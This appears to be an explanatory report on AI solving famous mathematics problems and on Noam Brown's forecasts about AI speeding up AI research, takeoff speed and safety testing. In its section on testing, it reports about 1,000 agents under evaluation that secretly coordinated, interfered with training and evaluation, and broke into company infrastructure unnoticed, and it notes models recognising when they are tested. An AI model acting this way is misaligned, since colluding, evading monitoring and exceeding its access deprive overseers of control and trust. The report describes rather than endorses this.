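Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel reported that mathematicians did not find the solution very informative (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The New York Times found them divided between excitement and fear that AI would weaken human understanding (*OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, 2026). In November, the website Plus Maths still reported "a lot of confusion about what has actually been proved and how".

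The objection does not affect whether the proof is correct. But mathematicians also want a proof to show why something is true and to give them ideas for the next problem, and a long proof that only a computer has checked may do neither. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can answer questions people could not, but weaker evidence that it can advance a field. This difference matters more outside mathematics. Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but biologists have no equivalent tool for a theory of ageing, so they would have to understand or test it before relying on it.

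Brown had said that mathematicians found the method of the Erdős disproof interesting and useful. A bigger result followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 350 further findings, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician quoted in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) said that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal". Within two weeks, human experts had worked through the proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the other papers.

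Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also a Millennium problem. It concerns how precisely one can estimate the number of primes below a given size. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Also on 20 November, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

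Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that a week earlier the forecasting site Metaculus still forecast a proof in about 2035, though many of its forecasters rarely update their predictions. Brown came much closer: before he joined OpenAI, he thought a proof was possible within five years if someone solved general reasoning, and it came in less than four.

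Brown had not called it likely, and he was thinking of a model, whereas Alpöge chose the setting for the argument himself. Near the finish, Claude "far outpaced" him, in Alpöge's words. Brown also guessed far too high a price. At a million dollars a token, even one token for each line of the Lean proof would have cost $17 trillion.

The Riemann hypothesis is in one respect better evidence of general mathematical ability than Navier–Stokes, because Brown and others had named it as a test for AI long before any model came close to solving it. It is therefore less open to the question a sceptic could reasonably ask after September, whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

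## 2026: how far Brown thinks AI can speed up AI research

If 10,000 agents could solve a famous mathematical problem in 88 hours, a similar number might work out how to build a better model, which could then design a better one still, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Some people expect it to cause a fast takeoff, in which superintelligence arrives within days or hours.

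Brown thinks AI is already helping to improve AI, but he does not expect a fast takeoff. He traces this to 2022 and 2023, when researchers were using language models to judge the quality of training data for new ones, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* (2026). In June 2026 he told No Priors that models were clearly speeding up work inside the laboratories, and that he expected "a gradual takeoff".

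### Why he does not expect an overnight explosion

His argument begins with test-time compute. Models get their best results only after thinking for a long time, so a model that could improve itself would still need that time to find each improvement. "Time itself becomes a bottleneck," he said. Brown thinks the overnight scenario, in which one breakthrough leads immediately to the next, can't happen if each breakthrough takes days or weeks of thought.

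This is a good reason to doubt a takeoff within hours, but a weaker reason to doubt one within months. Running many agents at once shortens the wait, which is the purpose of Brown's own research. He also says each new model can do the same work much more cheaply, and if part of that saving comes from shorter thinking, the wait also gets shorter with each generation.

Mathematics needs little besides thought, but a new idea for training a model has to be tested in experiments. By Xu's account, Brown told Patel in September that the need for experiments was the main limit on recursive self-improvement, because many of them must run one after another, a point he had made on Latent Space in 2025. Researchers can save time by trying ideas on small models first, but Brown said on No Priors that a lot of research is hard to do at small scale. Work on cooperating agents is especially hard to do that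 way because it needs the strongest models.

Computing power limits how many experiments can run at once. Patel asked how much less progress OpenAI would make with a hundredth of its computing power if the smartest people in the world all worked there. Brown agreed that it would make noticeably less, but not a hundred times less. He evidently thinks better researchers can partly make up for having less computing power, and AIs doing research presumably could too. But their extra ideas would be less useful if they all had to wait for the same machines.

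If some tasks become 100 times faster, Brown said on No Priors, "you get bottlenecked by the things that don't". He gave no figures for how much of the work AI doesn't speed up, so these numbers are only an illustration. If a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days.

| Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | New length of a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
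|---|---|---|
| One third | 67 days | 1.5 times |
| Two thirds | 34 days | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 times |

Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law. It explains how AI can write code very quickly while the research as a whole goes only two or three times faster. The last few percent of the work matter most, since raising the share that AI speeds up from 90% to 99% makes the whole project five times faster again.

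The shares in the table can also change. Brown predicts a takeoff because he expects the slow parts of research to shrink as models improve. His description of it as "gradual" depends on those parts shrinking one at a time. If a model could predict results well enough for researchers to skip most experiments, for example, much of the waiting would disappear at once, and research could speed up abruptly.

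### Faster code, but no better algorithm

Research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, was one of the slow parts of AI research in June 2026. Brown's evidence came from asking models to optimise the poker algorithms he had developed for his doctorate. They made the code about 1,000 times faster, and he said it was "shocking to see how inefficient I was".

Then Brown asked the model for an algorithm better than his own or anyone else's. He told it to look at all the published work, combine what it found and try to come up with something new. It couldn't, even when he gave it a lot of time. He thought it might eventually succeed with a scaffold that narrowed the task.

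The failure came on a task that looks suited to long thinking. A better poker algorithm is hard to find but should be fairly easy to recognise, since one can run it and see whether it finds a strong strategy with less computation. The difficulty was probably coming up with a promising idea. However, this was one expert's informal test in a field where good researchers had already spent years looking for improvements, and most people with doctorates in computer science would fail it too.

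Even routine work took some of Brown's time, because he had to check it. He once asked an earlier model how much he would lose if he had put $100 in the pot and then folded. The model answered $92, and when he objected, it replied that this was close enough to $100. Anyone who gets answers like this has to read all of the model's output, and a faster model doesn't shorten the reading. Brown found GPT-5.5 far better in this respect.

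His forecast that a model might soon reproduce his whole PhD thesis unaided can be checked between late December 2026 and late June 2027. He said only that he "wouldn't be surprised", so a miss would count little against him. A success would be impressive, but it would mainly show that AI can carry out a long project whose central ideas are already published. Inventing a better poker method, which the models failed to do, would be stronger evidence of research taste.

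In May 2026 Brown also said that AI would soon write research papers from start to finish. How much that would speed up research depends on who picks the question. A model that can do everything after that saves a researcher months of work, but someone still has to choose a question worth the effort.

Brown said on No Priors that models' research taste was improving with every release, although "it's still bad in my opinion". He expected that at some point it might suddenly become good enough to be useful, as had happened with their programming and mathematics.

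According to Xu, Brown also gave Patel a reason why uneven abilities might not hold AI back much. An AI system only needs to be good at building a better learner, which can then be more general. Machine learning also has clear measures of success, whereas nobody has a score for which branch of mathematics is worth exploring.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, is less sure. In Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language report *How Far Are We from RSI?*, he distinguishes research with a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can state in advance. His example is the origin of GPT, when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next word in large amounts of text while DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. He considers this a leap of intuition that optimising the old goal would not have produced.

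Brown's career partly supports O'Neill. Computer-poker researchers had a good measure of success, but for years it only led them to add more buckets, and Brown got the idea of search from watching professionals play. But once he tried search, the usual measure immediately showed how much it helped. An AI system with poor taste but enough computing power to try many odd ideas might have found it too. This approach would work less well for training large models, where testing each odd idea can take weeks and cost a great deal of money.

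### How large a speed-up he expects

By Xu's account, Brown did not think in the September interview with Patel that a hundredfold acceleration of AI research overnight was the most likely outcome. He said even a threefold speed-up would be enormous because progress was already so fast, but he could not rule out a speed-up of 50% or tenfold.

If research moved 50% faster, a year's worth of progress would take eight months. At three times the pace it would take four months, and at ten times about five weeks. In the illustration above, these speeds correspond to AI speeding up between a third and about nine tenths of the work. Brown did not say when he expected research to reach any of these speeds.

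Even a tenfold speedup is well short of a takeoff in hours. But a laboratory that sustained it for a year would make ten years of progress at the September 2026 rate, and the public might not be reassured to hear that called "gradual". Brown's argument against an overnight explosion is also little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive, so someone could accept every step of it and still agree with his interviewer, Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026) defends that date at length in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

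### The speed already reached at Anthropic

Brown's range is about the future, but the best evidence for the present comes from METR, which studied Anthropic using the company's internal data. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

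METR's factor of two and Brown's factor of three have different starting points, so comparing them doesn't show that his forecast has nearly come true. METR compared the present with an earlier period, while Brown was asking how much faster research might go than it already did in September 2026. If OpenAI had sped up as much as Anthropic and then tripled its pace, it would be moving six times as fast as in the earlier period.

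The estimate supports the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research. A doubling is also roughly what one would expect if models did part of the work (half, in the illustration) extremely fast while people or machines remained slow at the rest. The estimate is weaker evidence about what comes next, because research on its way to a fast takeoff would also pass through a doubling. METR looked at well-specified tasks, so its figure is little evidence of whether models are gaining research taste.

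The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra expect much faster progress than Brown does. The technologist and author Ramez Naam expects slower progress. METR's figure does not show who is right, because their claims are all about speeds that nobody has reached yet.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, is also more specific than Brown. Zhang reports that Schulman thinks that in three or four years AI may outperform the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer. Schulman, O'Neill and Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, all find it credible that AI researchers will become ten times as productive within two years.

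That describes a researcher's productivity, while the similar figure at the top of Brown's range describes the pace of research. Ten times as many good ideas do not produce ten times as much progress if the computing power for testing them grows more slowly. A tenfold rise in productivity could therefore speed up research only threefold, so Schulman's group and Brown may disagree less than they appear to.

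Schulman has similar doubts to Brown's. He says new models amaze people when they come out but seem dull after some use, partly because their judgement is still poor, and he thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect. Millidge adds that for the loop to run by itself, a system would have to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose the next goal, and keep doing this for a long time without getting off track. Work like this makes up most of the gap between 90% and 99% in the table. So people who agree about how well AI writes code can still disagree widely about how fast research will go, if they disagree about when models will be able to do this other work.

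### Less time to test, and better models kept inside

Brown thinks the pace already causes a problem for safety testing. In September he said new models were coming out about every two months. Models can now work on tasks that take days rather than hours, and he expects this to reach months. The only way to be sure what a model can do in three months is to run it for three months. A laboratory that releases a model every two months can't finish that test before the release.

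Users have the same problem. When OpenAI introduced a command that lets a model keep working until it reaches a goal, some of the first tasks ran for over a week. Brown says people did not realise how important the command was until those tasks finished.

Brown suggested on No Priors that testers could measure how performance rises up to a fixed budget and then project the curve further. He pointed to AISI's finding that models were still improving after 100 million tokens, and said the improvement was gradual enough to show a slope. Projection would be better than stopping at a small budget. It is riskier for dangerous abilities than for benchmark scores, because an average score can rise smoothly while a single task, such as breaking into a particular system, goes from impossible to possible. The obvious alternative is to delay releases, but Brown said there was a lot of competitive pressure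 against that.

More time might not be enough either, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. According to Xu, Brown said that models given a mathematics problem and a folder containing the answer would leave the folder alone because they recognised it as a trap. This behaviour is weak evidence of what the models would do elsewhere.

He was thinking of a recent failure in which about 1,000 agents that OpenAI was evaluating separately found an unexpected way to communicate and began to coordinate. Xu reports that over three months they interfered with training and evaluation and eventually broke into parts of the company's infrastructure, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Brown blamed weak security and switched-off monitoring, among other things, but he also thought people had expected too little of the models. "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate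 the AI," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Brown also expects laboratories to keep their best models internal for longer. As AI becomes more useful for research, a company may gain more from using a new model itself than from selling it. Keeping the model private also avoids helping competitors and attracting regulators. He therefore expects public models to fall well behind internal ones by default.

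The gap in ability between the models a laboratory has and those the public has can widen even if companies keep releasing models as often as they do now. Suppose the public always gets a model six months after the laboratory does. If research triples in speed, those six months contain as much progress as a year and a half did before. To keep the gap the same, the company would have to cut the delay to two months, which leaves even less time for testing. Brown's two worries therefore conflict, because a longer wait before release makes testing easier but widens the gap.

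Brown gave mathematics as an example. In September OpenAI's internal models could already solve several open problems, but mathematicians elsewhere had no access to those models. He called this an unfair advantage and told Patel he did not know how to weigh it against the reasons for holding a model back. OpenAI has not used the advantage as fully as it could. In June Brown had said the company was discouraging its mathematicians and physicists from spending all their time on open problems, because it wanted them to work on better models that scientists everywhere could use.

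A growing gap would also make forecasts like Brown's harder to check. Outsiders can measure public models, but if those are far behind the internal ones, the results will be out of date. METR could make its estimate only because Anthropic let it see internal data.

### What he has said since October 2026

Brown's most recent statement on the subject is from an episode of Sequoia Capital's *Training Data* podcast, published on 24 November 2026. According to Radar Digital, he expected AI to keep advancing rapidly over the following two years. The report gives no date for AGI or superintelligence.

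He also said promising students should leave university and join an AI lab now, and called this his most controversial opinion. He had hired people who left before their final year and said they had done exceptionally well. When the interviewer pointed out that Brown had finished his own studies, he replied that he had done so before the current boom.

The advice shows how much he thinks the next year or two matter. A student who takes it gives up a degree to start perhaps a year earlier, which makes sense only if that year is worth far more than an ordinary one. The advice also suggests he expects laboratories to keep needing new human researchers for some time. That fits his view that AI is changing what researchers do without yet replacing them. In the same interview, he named the need for human experts and the supply of computing power as obstacles to faster progress. But he may also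 think the chance to contribute will soon be gone, which would be a reason to hurry even if the jobs did not last.

Brown recruits for one of these laboratories, so the advice also benefits his employer. If he is wrong about the pace, students would be hurt most, since OpenAI could stop hiring and they would have no degree.
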